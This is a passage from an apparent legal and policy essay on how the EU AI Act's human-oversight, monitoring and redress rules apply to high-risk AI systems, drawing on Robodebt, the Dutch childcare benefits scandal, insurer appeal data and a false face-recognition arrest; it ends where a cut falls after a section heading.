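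While it investigates, the office could stop the system from deciding on applicants with varying pay and let it handle the rest. Gaube and colleagues give a similar example from radiology, in which a clinical lead suspends an AI tool for the affected uses and reports the problem to its vendor.

### The advantages of reviewing later

A later reviewer can use facts that nobody had at the time of the decision. In March, a caseworker must estimate what an applicant will earn that year. A year or so later, tax records show the applicant's actual income, and the office can compare thousands of its decisions with those records. A patient's blood sugar readings can show within hours that a dose of insulin was too high.

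Some outcomes never become known, however. A company that rejects job applicants on an AI system's advice can't observe how they would have performed.

Later review also takes less work per decision than prior approval, because reviewers can take a sample, read similar files together and concentrate on the groups with the most errors. But a wrongly refused applicant goes without aid while the office waits for better evidence.

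### Monitoring and incident duties in the AI Act

Several provisions of the AI Act support this kind of review.

| Provision | Who must act | What the Act requires |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) | Provider and deployer | The system records events automatically, and both keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise |
| Article 26(5) | Deployer | Monitor the system; if its use may pose a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, inform the provider and the authority without undue delay and suspend use |
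| Article 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life |
| Article 20 | Provider | If the system may breach the Act, immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate |
| Article 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to the authority, generally within 15 days of becoming aware of them, or sooner in some cases, such as a death |

Serious incidents include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so a pattern of discriminatory refusals could qualify even if nobody is physically hurt. For medical devices such as the insulin pump, the AI Act's reporting duty covers only breaches of this kind, and medical device law governs the reporting of injuries.

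None of these duties expressly requires the benefits office to find everyone it has wrongly refused and reopen their cases, though national administrative law may. The minimum period for keeping logs is also only six months. If the office deletes its logs then and discovers the payslip rule after two years, it may no longer be able to tell which refusals the rule affected.

### Does this count as human oversight?

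In Principle separates oversight "in the narrow sense", under Article 14, from broader oversight, which includes keeping logs and monitoring a system after its sale. It still accepts that later review can satisfy parts of Article 14. In its view, an organisation may review only selected outputs afterwards, such as those that applicants challenge, if people can undo the system's effects. It recommends periodically testing other outputs as well.

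The same log can serve both human oversight under Article 14 and the provider's monitoring under Article 72. If the person assigned to oversee the aid system samples yesterday's refusals and can withdraw the wrong ones, she is using two powers listed in Article 14(4), to monitor the system and to reverse its output. An analyst at the software company who compares error rates across 50 benefits offices is carrying out the provider's duty under Article 72. He may find a fault that no single office would notice, but he can't withdraw anyone's refusal. A provider therefore can't show that it complies with Article 14 just by pointing to its monitoring plan.

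It also matters whether the provider's instructions mention log review. In Principle infers deployers' duty to exercise oversight largely from their obligation to follow the instructions and assign competent people, because the Act never states that duty directly. If the instructions do not mention sampling, the office may have no specific duty to do it. The Act sets no sampling rate.

### Four conditions for correcting an error

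Later correction works only if the error leaves a trace and someone looks for it. The organisation must also be able to find everyone affected and restore their position by reversing the decisions.

Australia's Robodebt scheme and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal are hard tests of these conditions. In both, officials were already reviewing past payments to find money that recipients had to return, but they paid much less attention to their own mistakes.

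### Robodebt

Robodebt used a simple rule rather than a learning system. The AI Act would probably not have covered it, because recital 12 excludes software that only executes rules written by people. Robodebt is relevant here because of how its errors came to light and how hard they were to correct.

Manthorpe's *Services Australia's Income Compliance Program* (2021), a report by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, explains that Australia calculates benefits from a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office records income for the year. If people did not explain a difference between the tax office's records and the welfare agency's, the agency spread their annual income evenly over the relevant fortnights and calculated a debt from the result.

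Suppose a woman received benefits and earned nothing for half a year, then earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the other half. Her income for the year was A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. She had truthfully reported no income while on benefits, but under the rule she appeared to have hidden A$1,000 every fortnight.

The scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019. According to *Accountability and justice*, a 2022 Senate inquiry report, the government raised about A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against roughly 433,000 people. It pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million.

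APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, notes that the scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. The Ombudsman reported on it in April 2017, but mostly recommended better letters, support and training, along with an evaluation of the risk of recovering too much. The agency accepted every recommendation. In April 2019 the Ombudsman found significant progress, and seven months later the government stopped using averages as the only evidence of a debt. The agency and the Ombudsman had spent years improving the process around a rule that should not have been used.

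Individual reviews did not reveal the problem either. Osborne, in *Minister, officials ignored robodebt deaths and harm*, quotes the later Royal Commission's finding that deaths associated with the scheme may have led to reviews of those cases, but not to a substantive or systemic review. The EDPS reports that many staff processed debt notices without proper review because managers set targets for the number of notices rather than their accuracy.

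**Had the error left a trace?** Only an indirect one. The agency had not recorded which debts relied on averaging, so its staff had to search the files by hand for signs such as identical earnings in one fortnight after another. When they widened the search in February 2020, they found more than 97,000 additional debts. The total rose from about 470,000 in May to 525,648 in August. (These are debts, and some people had more than one.)

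The agency kept collecting each debt until staff had classified it as averaged, because its computer system could not easily freeze only averaged debts. Manthorpe thought the agency should have frozen all the debts, since pausing a valid debt does much less harm than collecting an invalid one. A benefits office could avoid both problems by recording the rule and data behind each decision and making sure it can pause all decisions of the same type.

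The agency found most of the people affected. In June 2020 it estimated that its search might have missed between 2,000 and 6,000 averaged debts. It also had to reach people who no longer received benefits. Services Australia's *Robodebt refunds* acknowledges that the agency still owes money to a very small number of former customers because it lacks their contact or bank details.

Delay makes mistakes harder to put right. In a separate case, people had repaid too much to the same agency. SBS News' *Nearly 44,000 Australians are owed Centrelink refunds. Some died without knowing* reported that around 2,700 of those owed money had died before anyone identified the problem.

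The agency cancelled unpaid debts and made most of the refunds between July and November 2020, up to five years after the first debts. But the refunds did not compensate people for the illness or financial loss the debts had caused. A first class action paid about A$112 million in 2022, and a court approved another A$475 million in June 2026. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) capped compensation for personal injury, including psychiatric illness, at A$50,000 and allowed claims by the families of people whose deaths the debts had contributed to.

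The new compensation went only to people who registered for it. About 125,000 of the estimated 450,000 people affected registered, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). In *New robodebt class action settlement*, Services Australia expects individually assessed payments to begin in mid-2028, thirteen years after the first debts.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

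The Dutch tax authority used a learning system, though the system didn't cause all the harm. The Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a parliamentary inquiry, describes a model that learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications for childcare allowance and selected suspicious ones for officials to check by hand. The Dutch data protection authority found that the model had used nationality in a discriminatory way, at least between March 2016 and October 2018.

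Decisions by people caused much of the remaining harm. Officials who suspected fraud at a childcare organisation stopped the allowances of all its customers before investigating individual parents. Under an "all or nothing" approach, a small error could cost a parent the whole allowance. A parent who had received €10,000 and failed to pay €200 of her own contribution could owe the full €10,000. If the authority also thought her grossly negligent, she had to repay it in 24 monthly instalments and could lose her car or home if she couldn't pay.

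A learning system of this kind can make a pattern check misleading. Suppose 10% of the applications from each of two groups of 1,000 people contain errors, but the model selects half of the first group for checking and only 5% of the second. Officials will find about 50 errors in the first group and 5 in the second, so the model will seem to have been right to select more people from the first group. If the model then learns from these results, its bias may grow. Only a random sample from both groups would show that their error rates are the same. The inquiry did not examine the authority's risk profiles, so it does not show whether this happened in the Dutch case.

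Officials had seen signs of the problem for years. In August 2013, staff at the social affairs ministry reported that full repayment was a very severe penalty for parents who had been misled by advertisements for free childcare. Four years later, the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families in one case. The responsible state secretary considered the case isolated and began to doubt this only in March 2019. The country's highest administrative court ended the "all or nothing" approach that October, and reports in March 2020 showed the problems were much wider.

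The authority had a financial reason not to look for its own errors. From 2013 it received €25 million for extra checks, and it had to recoup that sum each year by reducing the benefits it awarded incorrectly. A review that found parents had been right would have made this target harder to reach. The people who check past decisions should therefore not depend on the savings from those decisions.

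The known number of victims kept growing. DutchNews.nl (2021) reported that the authorities had labelled at least 10,000 people as fraudsters, and *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (DutchNews.nl, 2024) put the number of wrongly accused parents in the tens of thousands. An organisation that had reopened only the 232 known cases would have missed nearly all the victims.

The government promised each family at least €30,000, but money could restore only part of what they had lost. Some parents had lost their jobs, marriages or homes, and NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov’t was “blind to the people* (2024) reported that hundreds of children had been taken from their families because of the scandal. DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) reported that in February 2024 many parents were still waiting for effective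 compensation, and that one couple who had testified at a second parliamentary inquiry were still trying to get their children back from foster care.

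## Can explanation and complaint rights stand in for human oversight?

An organisation that never looks for its own errors may still hear about them from the people it has harmed. EU law lets those people ask for an explanation, complain to an authority and, after some automated decisions, have a person review the decision. A benefits office might therefore hope to let its aid system run and correct only the decisions that applicants challenge.

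Oversight and redress can end in the same act, such as a caseworker withdrawing a refusal, but they get there differently.

| | Human oversight | Redress |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts it? | The organisation | The affected person |
| When? | Before, during or after the effect | After the person has learned of the decision and come to doubt it |
| Who bears the effort? | The provider and the deployer | The affected person first, then whoever handles the complaint |
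| Who acts? | The overseer | The organisation, an authority or a court |
| One case or all? | It can cover every case, including those nobody challenges | Usually one, unless the organisation or an authority changes the practice behind it |

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows why the last row matters. In 2017, members of the country's appeals tribunal began ruling that averaged income could not prove a debt. The people who had appealed won, but the agency kept using averages against everyone else until November 2019.

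### The right to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act, reproduced in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, entitles a person to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer. These must cover the role the AI system played in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right depends on three conditions:

- **The system** must be a high-risk one listed in Annex III, other than those for critical infrastructure. An applicant for aid is covered. A patient with an insulin pump is not, because the pump is high-risk under product law.
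- **The decision** must be one the deployer took on the basis of the system's output. A caseworker may have made the final choice.
- **The effect** must be legal or similarly significant, and the person must consider it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She doesn't have to prove that harm before she asks.

EU or national law can restrict the Article 86 right or exempt particular systems. Article 86 also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and the GDPR provides a similar one for automated decisions. A commentary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that this overlap may limit Article 86's practical impact.

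That seems right, and the room left for Article 86 may be smaller still. Since *SCHUFA*, a decision formally made by a person can count as automated under the GDPR if that person drew strongly on a score. Recital 171 of the AI Act describes the right to an explanation as covering decisions based "mainly" on the output. Article 86 would then add something only where a caseworker relied mainly on the rating but not so strongly that the GDPR already applied, and few applicants could tell whether that was true of their case.

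Article 86 doesn't require the deployer to decide again. Suppose the office explains that the system put an applicant's income at €1,450 a month, above a limit of €1,400, and that the caseworker agreed. The applicant sees that the figure comes from a payslip with overtime. The refusal still stands until someone withdraws it, so she needs another route, such as an objection to the office or an appeal to a court. The *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025) from Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium) points out that an explanation often makes such a route usable.

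The explanation may come too late, though. Article 86 sets no deadline for providing it, while national deadlines for challenging an official decision are often only a month or two. An applicant who waits for the explanation before appealing could miss the deadline.

It is also unclear whether anyone can use the right yet. Under ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, the Act has applied generally since 2 August 2026. Articles 85 and 86 are not among the postponed parts, but the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk are, and they start on 2 December 2027. A deployer could argue that until then there is no "high-risk AI system" to explain. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which already exists. Even if she is right, she may not know there is anything to ask about, because the deployer's duty to tell people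 that it is using a high-risk system on them (Article 26(11)) is also postponed.

Enforcement is weak too. The Act's penalty provisions, reproduced in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, set standard fines for breaches of most deployer duties but not of Article 86. Member states can set their own penalties for other infringements, and each decides whether and how far its public authorities can be fined. A benefits office that ignored a request for an explanation might therefore risk only a lawsuit.

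### Complaining to an authority

Article 85 lets any person or organisation complain to the market surveillance authority if they have grounds to believe that someone has infringed the Act. The complainant does not have to be the victim, so a charity that advises aid applicants could complain based on what it has seen in a hundred files.

The authority must take the complaint into account in its work and handle it under its own procedures. Article 85 sets no deadline for an answer and gives the complainant no right to a particular result. Under the GDPR, by contrast, a complainant can go to court if the data protection authority has not told her about the progress or outcome of her complaint within three months.

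More importantly, the complaint must concern an infringement of the Act, and a wrong decision is not necessarily one. An office may comply with every requirement of the Act and still wrongly refuse an applicant because a caseworker misread her income. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 170* leaves such cases to the remedies that EU and national law already provide.

Article 85 is more useful against missing oversight. Once Article 14 applies, an applicant who discovers that nobody at the office can reverse the system's refusals could report this to the authority, which could make the provider or the office fix the problem for everyone. She would first have to find the right authority. The Commission's AI Office has a complaint form for the AI systems it supervises, but according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*, complaints about other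 systems go to national authorities under national procedures.

### Human intervention under the GDPR

Of these rights, the one in Article 22(3) of the GDPR comes closest to oversight. Where an organisation makes a fully automated decision because a contract requires it or the person has consented, she must at least be able to obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. (Where a law authorises the automation, that law has to contain its own safeguards. This is the usual situation for a public benefits office.)

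The right to express a view can improve a decision in a way that prior approval often can't. A caseworker checking a refusal sees only what is in the file, while the applicant can add what is missing, for example that the overtime was for one month. Melanie Fink's view that people are better at hearing those affected than at double-checking algorithms is a good argument for this right.

But it is slow. Under the GDPR's general rules, the organisation has a month to report what it has done about such a request, and can take two more if the request is complex. A lender that refuses a loan on 1 March and receives a challenge on 10 March may answer as late as 10 April, or 10 June if the challenge is complex. Article 22(3) does not suspend the refusal in the meantime.

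### What the Court required in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*

Nobody can contest a decision effectively without knowing what it was based on. The Court of Justice addressed this problem on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit agency, had found her insufficiently creditworthy. Yet her credit score was good, according to the legal blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025).

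An Austrian court had found, in a final decision, that the agency failed to give a customer meaningful information about the logic involved in its automated credit assessment. A different court had to enforce this decision but did not know what the agency had to hand over. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), summarises the Court's answer. The agency must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her personal data it used and how. It could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Sending her the algorithm is not enough, because most people could not use it.

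For the aid system, a useful explanation under this test might read, "We used an income of €1,450 from your May payslip. If your income had been €1,400 or less, the system would have rated you eligible." An applicant can check the income figure against her own records in a minute.

The Court also limited companies' ability to refuse access by citing trade secrets. A company that considers the information secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. A national rule that generally denies access whenever a trade secret is involved is incompatible with the GDPR.

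The judgment makes the right to an explanation much stronger, but the case also shows how hard redress can be to get. The dispute was over a €10 phone contract, and most people would have gone to another operator instead of pursuing it. The Court of Justice alone took more than two years, and even then the customer had won an explanation rather than a contract.

An explanation of this kind is also limited to how the system used the applicant's own data, and does not show how it treated others. Everyone whom the payslip rule wrongly refused could receive an accurate explanation and never suspect that the rule had wrongly refused other people too.

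### How many errors would complaints correct?

Suppose an aid system wrongly refuses 1,000 people. If 60% of them recognise the error, 20% of those complain and 80% of the complaints succeed, the office corrects

*1,000 × 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 96*

refusals, and the other 904 people go without aid they were entitled to. These percentages are invented, but they make it possible to see which of them matters most.

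| Situation | Wrongful refusals prevented or corrected |
|---|---|
| Complaints only, as above | 96 |
| All complaints succeed | 120 |
| Better explanations help 90% of people recognise the error | 144 |
| Twice as many people complain (40%) | 192 |
| Everyone who recognises the error complains | 480 |
| Caseworkers catch half the errors before the letters go out, then complaints as in the first row | 548 |

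In the last row, prior review prevents 500 wrongful refusals and complaints correct about 48 of the remaining 500. Complaints alone couldn't match this even if everyone who recognised an error complained, because 400 people would never recognise theirs and a fifth of the complaints would fail.

Handling complaints more fairly helps least here, because it can raise the success rate from 80% to 100% only for the 120 people who complained. An organisation that wants redress to work would gain more by making errors easy to recognise and complaints easy to file.

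The figure of 48 is probably a little too high, because it assumes the caseworkers' review and the applicants' complaints catch errors independently. An obvious error is easier for both to see. If caseworkers caught 400 of the 600 errors that applicants would have recognised and 100 of the other 400, only 200 recognisable errors would remain, and complaints would correct 32 of them. The total number of errors corrected would still be 532.

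### Appeals against US health insurers

Real organisations rarely know how many of their decisions are wrong, but some publish how many people appeal. Among the best figures are those for Medicare Advantage, the private plans through which more than half of the people in Medicare, the US public insurance mainly for older people, get their cover. These plans often require "prior authorization", meaning that the insurer must agree to a treatment before it will pay. (This is the insurer's decision about the patient, and has nothing to do with a person approving an AI system's output.)

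KFF, a US health policy research organisation, reports in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) that insurers denied 4.1 million such requests in full or in part that year. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and the insurers partly or fully overturned 80.7% of those. Appeals therefore changed only about 380,000, or 9%, of all the denials.

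The US health department's inspector general looked more closely at care after a hospital stay. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) gives figures for nursing facilities from 19 insurers in June 2024. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) gives the inspector general's results for two more expensive kinds of care. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

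| Type of care | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appealed denials overturned | Share of all denials overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All services | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |

Newer data are less complete. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that six large insurers, covering 69% of people in Medicare Advantage, denied 12% of standard requests in 2025 and overturned 67% of the denials that people appealed. The insurers did not have to publish the number of appeals, so the share of all denials that were overturned is unknown.

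The 9% and the 96 in 1,000 from the invented example measure different things. The example starts from wrongful refusals, whereas many of the insurers' denials were presumably correct. The insurers' denials also include decisions made without AI. Some insurers use AI to review requests, but the published figures don't separate those cases from the rest.

A high success rate on appeal doesn't prove that the denials that weren't appealed were wrong. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, and some appeals succeed because they supply a document missing from the first request. KFF mentions that insurers may also give in to keep an appeal from reaching an independent reviewer, since losing there would hurt their quality ratings.

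The inspector general was nevertheless concerned about the nursing-facility denials that nobody appealed. Of 1,000 denials, patients or doctors appealed 180, and insurers overturned 171. If a tenth of the other 820 denials were also wrong, appeals corrected about two-thirds of the errors. If the unappealed denials were wrong as often as the appealed ones, appeals corrected only 18%. The appeal data fit either case, and only a random sample of the unappealed denials could show how often they were wrong.

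Patients whose appeals succeeded still had to wait for care. A first denial delayed post-acute care by five to six days on average, and patients often spent that time in hospital, paying a daily share of the cost.

### Complaints about online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to give users reasons when they remove a post or suspend an account, and larger platforms must also let users complain free of charge. Platforms must give these reasons without being asked, whereas under Article 86 of the AI Act people have to request an explanation.

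The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users had challenged 165 million decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems by February 2026. The platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million, far more than any court could have. In the first half of 2025, outside settlement bodies reviewed only about 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of closed cases.

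The Commission didn't publish the total number of decisions beside these figures, but a rough estimate is possible for the second half of 2025. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected 630 million statements of reasons from the eight largest social media platforms in the EU. Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a blog post totalling the platforms' own reports, counted about 38 million complaints for the four with the most complaints. If both sets of figures are roughly right, users challenged about 6% of all decisions and got about 2% of all decisions reversed.

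That estimate could be well off. Trujillo and colleagues found problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness on all eight platforms. Some of the complaints came from people who had reported a post and objected when it stayed up. As with the US insurers, people and automated systems both made the decisions, and the users who complained were not a random sample.

Reversal rates are a poor measure of accuracy, even among platforms under the same rules. In Maynard's figures, they range from 9.6% at YouTube to 93.5% at the online shop SHEIN, with TikTok at 46.2%. YouTube's lower rate could mean that it makes fewer mistakes than TikTok or that it reviews complaints less generously. YouTube also imposed about 1.5 million suspensions for manifestly unfounded complaints in those six months. Many were no doubt deserved, but users who know of the penalty may hesitate to file justified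 complaints.

Redress is also easy on social media. Users usually notice when a post disappears, and they can complain in a few clicks. A job applicant whom an AI system leaves off a shortlist often gets no reason, and cannot know whether a better-calibrated system would have included her.

### Finland and France

Some national laws let an authority decide automatically and rely on human review afterwards. There is a decent economic argument for this. Suppose 1,000 of an office's 20,000 refusals are wrong, and reading a file takes 20 minutes. Reviewing every refusal in advance takes about 6,700 hours. If that review catches half the errors, each correction takes more than 13 hours. Suppose instead that the office reviews only the refusals people challenge, and that complaints come from 5% of the rightly refused and the 120 wrongly refused applicants from the earlier example. The office then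 reads 1,070 files in about 360 hours and corrects 96 refusals, at under 4 hours each. Each correction takes less staff time because the applicants do the work of selecting which files to review.

Finland changed its Administrative Procedure Act in 2023 to allow automated decisions by public authorities. A person affected must be able to have a human reconsider the decision free of charge, unless the authority granted what she asked for.

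Finland combines later review with limits on what an authority may automate. An authority may automate a decision only if the matter needs no case-by-case judgement, or if an official has already made the necessary judgements. The system must follow rules that people wrote in advance on the basis of the applicable law. This excludes a model that has learned its criteria from past cases, such as one that estimates how likely an applicant is to be ineligible. Finland also requires the authority to document the system, monitor its quality and formally decide to put it into use, which amounts to anticipatory oversight and ex post review.

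France reached a similar position in its Constitutional Council's decision of 12 June 2018 (no. 2018-765 DC). The Council upheld a law that allowed administrative decisions based solely on an algorithm, because the law attached several safeguards:

- The decision must mention that the authority used an algorithm, and the authority must explain its main characteristics on request. If it can't do so without revealing a protected secret, it may not rely on the algorithm alone.
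- The person can ask the authority to reconsider, and the authority may not then rely on the algorithm alone.
- The algorithm may not process sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin.

The Council added that the authority must control the algorithm well enough to explain in detail how it worked in an individual case. An authority therefore can't base a decision solely on an algorithm that revises its own rules without the authority's control and validation. This is less restrictive of learning systems than the Finnish law, since an authority could train a model, validate it and then keep it fixed.

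These laws are the best precedent for an organisation that wants to correct errors only when people complain, but the support they offer is limited. The Finnish model mostly covers rule-based systems, which generally fall outside the AI Act, and a national law that satisfies the GDPR doesn't exempt a high-risk system from Article 14.

In both countries, the authority also has to know what its system does before it decides anyone's case. Robodebt shows why a right of appeal is a poor substitute for that knowledge. People harmed by the scheme could appeal, but a lawyer who compared its averaging rule with the law in 2015 could have stopped it before the first letter went out.

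## What does Article 14 require when effects are immediate or irreversible?

A right to complain is of little use if the harm is complete before anyone can file a complaint. How soon an effect follows and whether anyone can undo it are separate questions, though people who want earlier intervention often treat "immediate and irreversible" as a single property. There is little time to intervene before an immediate effect, and intervening afterwards achieves little if the effect is irreversible. Overseeing individual outputs is hardest when an effect is both immediate and irreversible.

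### Speed and reversibility

The table places four cases by these two properties and lists the oversight that remains possible in each.

| | Mostly or partly reversible | Irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| **The effect follows at once** | A bank's system blocks a card payment. People can set limits in advance and lift the block afterwards | An automatic pump delivers insulin. People can set limits in advance and respond to alarms, but cannot take the dose back |
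| **The effect follows after days or weeks** | A benefits office cuts a monthly payment. People can approve the cut, hold it back, or reverse it and pay the arrears | A state deports someone whose asylum claim a system helped to assess. People can approve or suspend the removal, but later review may come too late for that person |

(The card payment is only a comparison, since the Act's high-risk list exempts the detection of financial fraud from its entry on creditworthiness.)

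Whether an effect is "fast" depends on how long a person needs to review the decision. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on using AI to build, test and defend software, compares the time available for a decision with the time a competent person needs to review it. If the review takes longer than the time available, nobody can approve each action. Suppose an office decides to cut a benefit in 25 days' time. A caseworker who needs 20 minutes to read the file has 1,800 times as long as she needs. If a pump delivers each dose five seconds after calculating it and a doctor needs a minute to review it, the doctor has a twelfth of the time needed. The review time should also include any wait for the reviewer, for example if the reviewer is asleep.

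The same paper ranks reversibility as the most important criterion for automating an action, because it keeps an error from doing permanent harm. But some actions can be reversed only for a limited time. If the office restores the benefit before the 28th, the recipient loses nothing. A week later it can pay the arrears but perhaps not the late fee on her rent, and after an eviction it can't give her back her home. An insulin dose can't be undone, but a patient who notices the mistake early can eat sugar and may avoid serious harm. A provider therefore needs to know how soon an output takes effect and how long after that the harm becomes permanent.

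An organisation can also shorten the time between a decision and its effect by running the system later. If the office ran its system on the 27th instead of the 3rd, it would have one day to catch mistakes instead of 25.

### Reversibility in Article 7(2)

Article 14 does not mention irreversible effects. The Act addresses them most clearly in Article 7, which lets the European Commission add uses to the high-risk list in Annex III. Under Article 7(2)(i), the Commission must consider how easily people can correct or reverse an outcome. Outcomes that harm health, safety or fundamental rights "shall not be considered to be easily corrigible or reversible". The 2026 amendments left this wording unchanged, and the current text appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

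Article 14 protects the same three interests. A supporter of the before-effect reading could therefore argue that the Act regards every harm Article 14 covers as hard to reverse. On that argument, a power to reverse outputs afterwards can never be enough.

This takes Article 7(2) too far. The criterion helps the Commission decide which uses belong on the list, not how people must oversee them. All high-risk systems can harm at least one of the three interests, so the criterion can't distinguish between them. Applied directly to Article 14, it would treat a benefit cut that the office corrects before payday the same as a deportation, although Article 14(3) requires measures to match the risks. It would also leave the word "reverse" in Article 14(4)(d) with almost no application. And the Commission would not use Article 7(2) to classify the insulin pump, which is high-risk under product law.

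The lawmakers evidently didn't want a dangerous use to stay off the high-risk list just because someone promised to fix mistakes later. By the same logic, a provider that relies on reversal under Article 14 should have to show that reversal works in the time available. Article 7(2)(k) supports this, because it requires the Commission to consider whether EU law already offers effective redress but excludes claims for damages. If the prospect of compensation doesn't make a use less risky for classification, it's hard to see why it should do so under Article 14.

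Article 9(5) is a better guide to the oversight a particular system needs. It requires the provider to judge the remaining risk acceptable for each hazard as well as overall. A pump maker therefore can't offset a serious overdose risk from a faulty sensor by showing that the pump prevents many other problems.

Nannini and colleagues apply this test to an agent's irreversible actions and extend it to other high-risk systems. Under this test, a person must be able to intervene beforehand only if the remaining risk would otherwise be unacceptable. This gives "appropriate and proportionate" in Article 14(4) a fairly definite meaning. The test's weakness is that the provider, who wants to sell the system, first judges what risk is acceptable.

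### Requiring approval first

The most cautious response is to require a person to approve each output before it takes effect. AESIA recommends this for both the aid system and the insulin pump. The aid system only proposes an amount and nobody needs an immediate answer, so an official can validate each proposal. For the pump, AESIA argues that applying a decision immediately could endanger the patient's health.

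The argument about aid is convincing. Officials have plenty of time, the possible harm is serious, and a review is a small burden by comparison, so approval seems appropriate and proportionate. The argument about the pump is weaker, because the pump's speed is a reason to want approval but can also make approval impossible. AESIA avoids this difficulty by describing a slow pump, which the patient loads only after the doctor has validated the dose. But many automatic pumps recalculate the dose every five minutes, or 288 times a day. If each approval took one minute, a doctor would spend nearly five hours a day approving doses for a single patient.

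Even with the slow pump, approval might not catch the fault that worries AESIA. The doctor validates the dose using blood values collected by the system, so if a damaged sensor reports a wrong but plausible value, the doctor may well approve the dose. AESIA suggests a "forced error" mode, which presents doctors with deliberately unsuitable doses to see whether they notice. It would rightly allow this only in a test environment, since a planted error in live use could lead to a patient receiving a wrong dose that nobody can take back.

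Requiring approval can also shift blame to the overseer without reducing the danger. Nannini and colleagues cite Melanie Fink's warning that an overseer may become a "liability sponge", absorbing responsibility for failures she could not realistically prevent. A patient who confirms a dose at three in the morning with nothing to check it against would be in that position.

An organisation might require human approval at first and relax that requirement later. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends matching human intervention to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, and reducing approval requirements for AI agents that prove reliable. This works well for common, reversible actions, but a good record is weaker evidence than it seems when mistakes are rare and irreversible. After 300 decisions without an error, the true error rate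 could still be about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 error-free decisions. An asylum authority could spend years collecting that evidence, and each mistake in the meantime might send someone into danger.

### An arrest after a false match

Robert Williams's arrest near Detroit shows what happens when approval fails and the effect is irreversible. In October 2018, a thief stole watches from a shop in Detroit. Michigan State Police ran a still from the security video through face recognition software, which returned Williams's old driving licence photo as a possible match. The report described the match as an investigative lead, not grounds for an arrest.

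Several people could have stopped the mistake. A detective put Williams's picture in a photo line-up, a security contractor who had seen only the video picked him out, and a magistrate signed the warrant. Police arrested Williams outside his home in January 2020, in front of his wife and daughters. During questioning the next day, he held the picture from the video beside his face to show that he was not the man in it. The police still kept him until that evening, about 30 hours after the arrest. Prosecutors dropped the case two weeks later.

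His release ended the detention but could not give him back the 30 hours or undo what his daughters had seen. Detroit compensated him with a $300,000 settlement in 2024. To protect his liberty, oversight had to work before the arrest.

The checks failed partly because they were not independent. Software that searches millions of photos for the most similar face tends to find people who look like the suspect, even if they are innocent. When the contractor chose the most similar face from the line-up, she largely repeated the software's comparison. Under the settlement, Detroit police may no longer arrest someone based on a face match alone, or on a match followed directly by a line-up. They need other evidence, such as a phone record or a witness who saw the crime. The two checks in Article 14(5) could fail in the same way.

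The police also had time, since about 15 months passed between the theft and the arrest. The arrest had irreversible effects, but it was not urgent, so looking for other evidence would have had little downside.

### Holding back the effect

An organisation can also make time for review by delaying an output, without requiring anyone to approve it. A review during such a delay is synchronous oversight in Baum and Laux's terms.

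Delaying the benefit cut for the 25 days before the payment date costs the office nothing, but a longer delay is harder to justify. Suppose the office cuts 100 people's benefits by €200 a month, 10 of them wrongly, and postpones every cut for an extra month so that recipients can respond. If it finds every mistake, it prevents €2,000 in wrongful cuts but overpays the other 90 people a total of €18,000.

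On money alone, this is a poor bargain, but the office can usually recover an overpayment from later instalments, whereas it can't reverse an eviction. Recovery can cause hardship too. The office could also postpone only the doubtful cuts. The EDPS gives the example of a welfare system that passes a case to a person when income records conflict with what the applicant declared. If the office postponed the 20 most doubtful cuts and these included 8 of the 10 mistakes, it would overpay 12 people a total of €2,400 and prevent €1,600 in wrongful cuts. This would be much easier to justify as proportionate, although two people would still lose money they were owed.

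### When a remedy must suspend a measure

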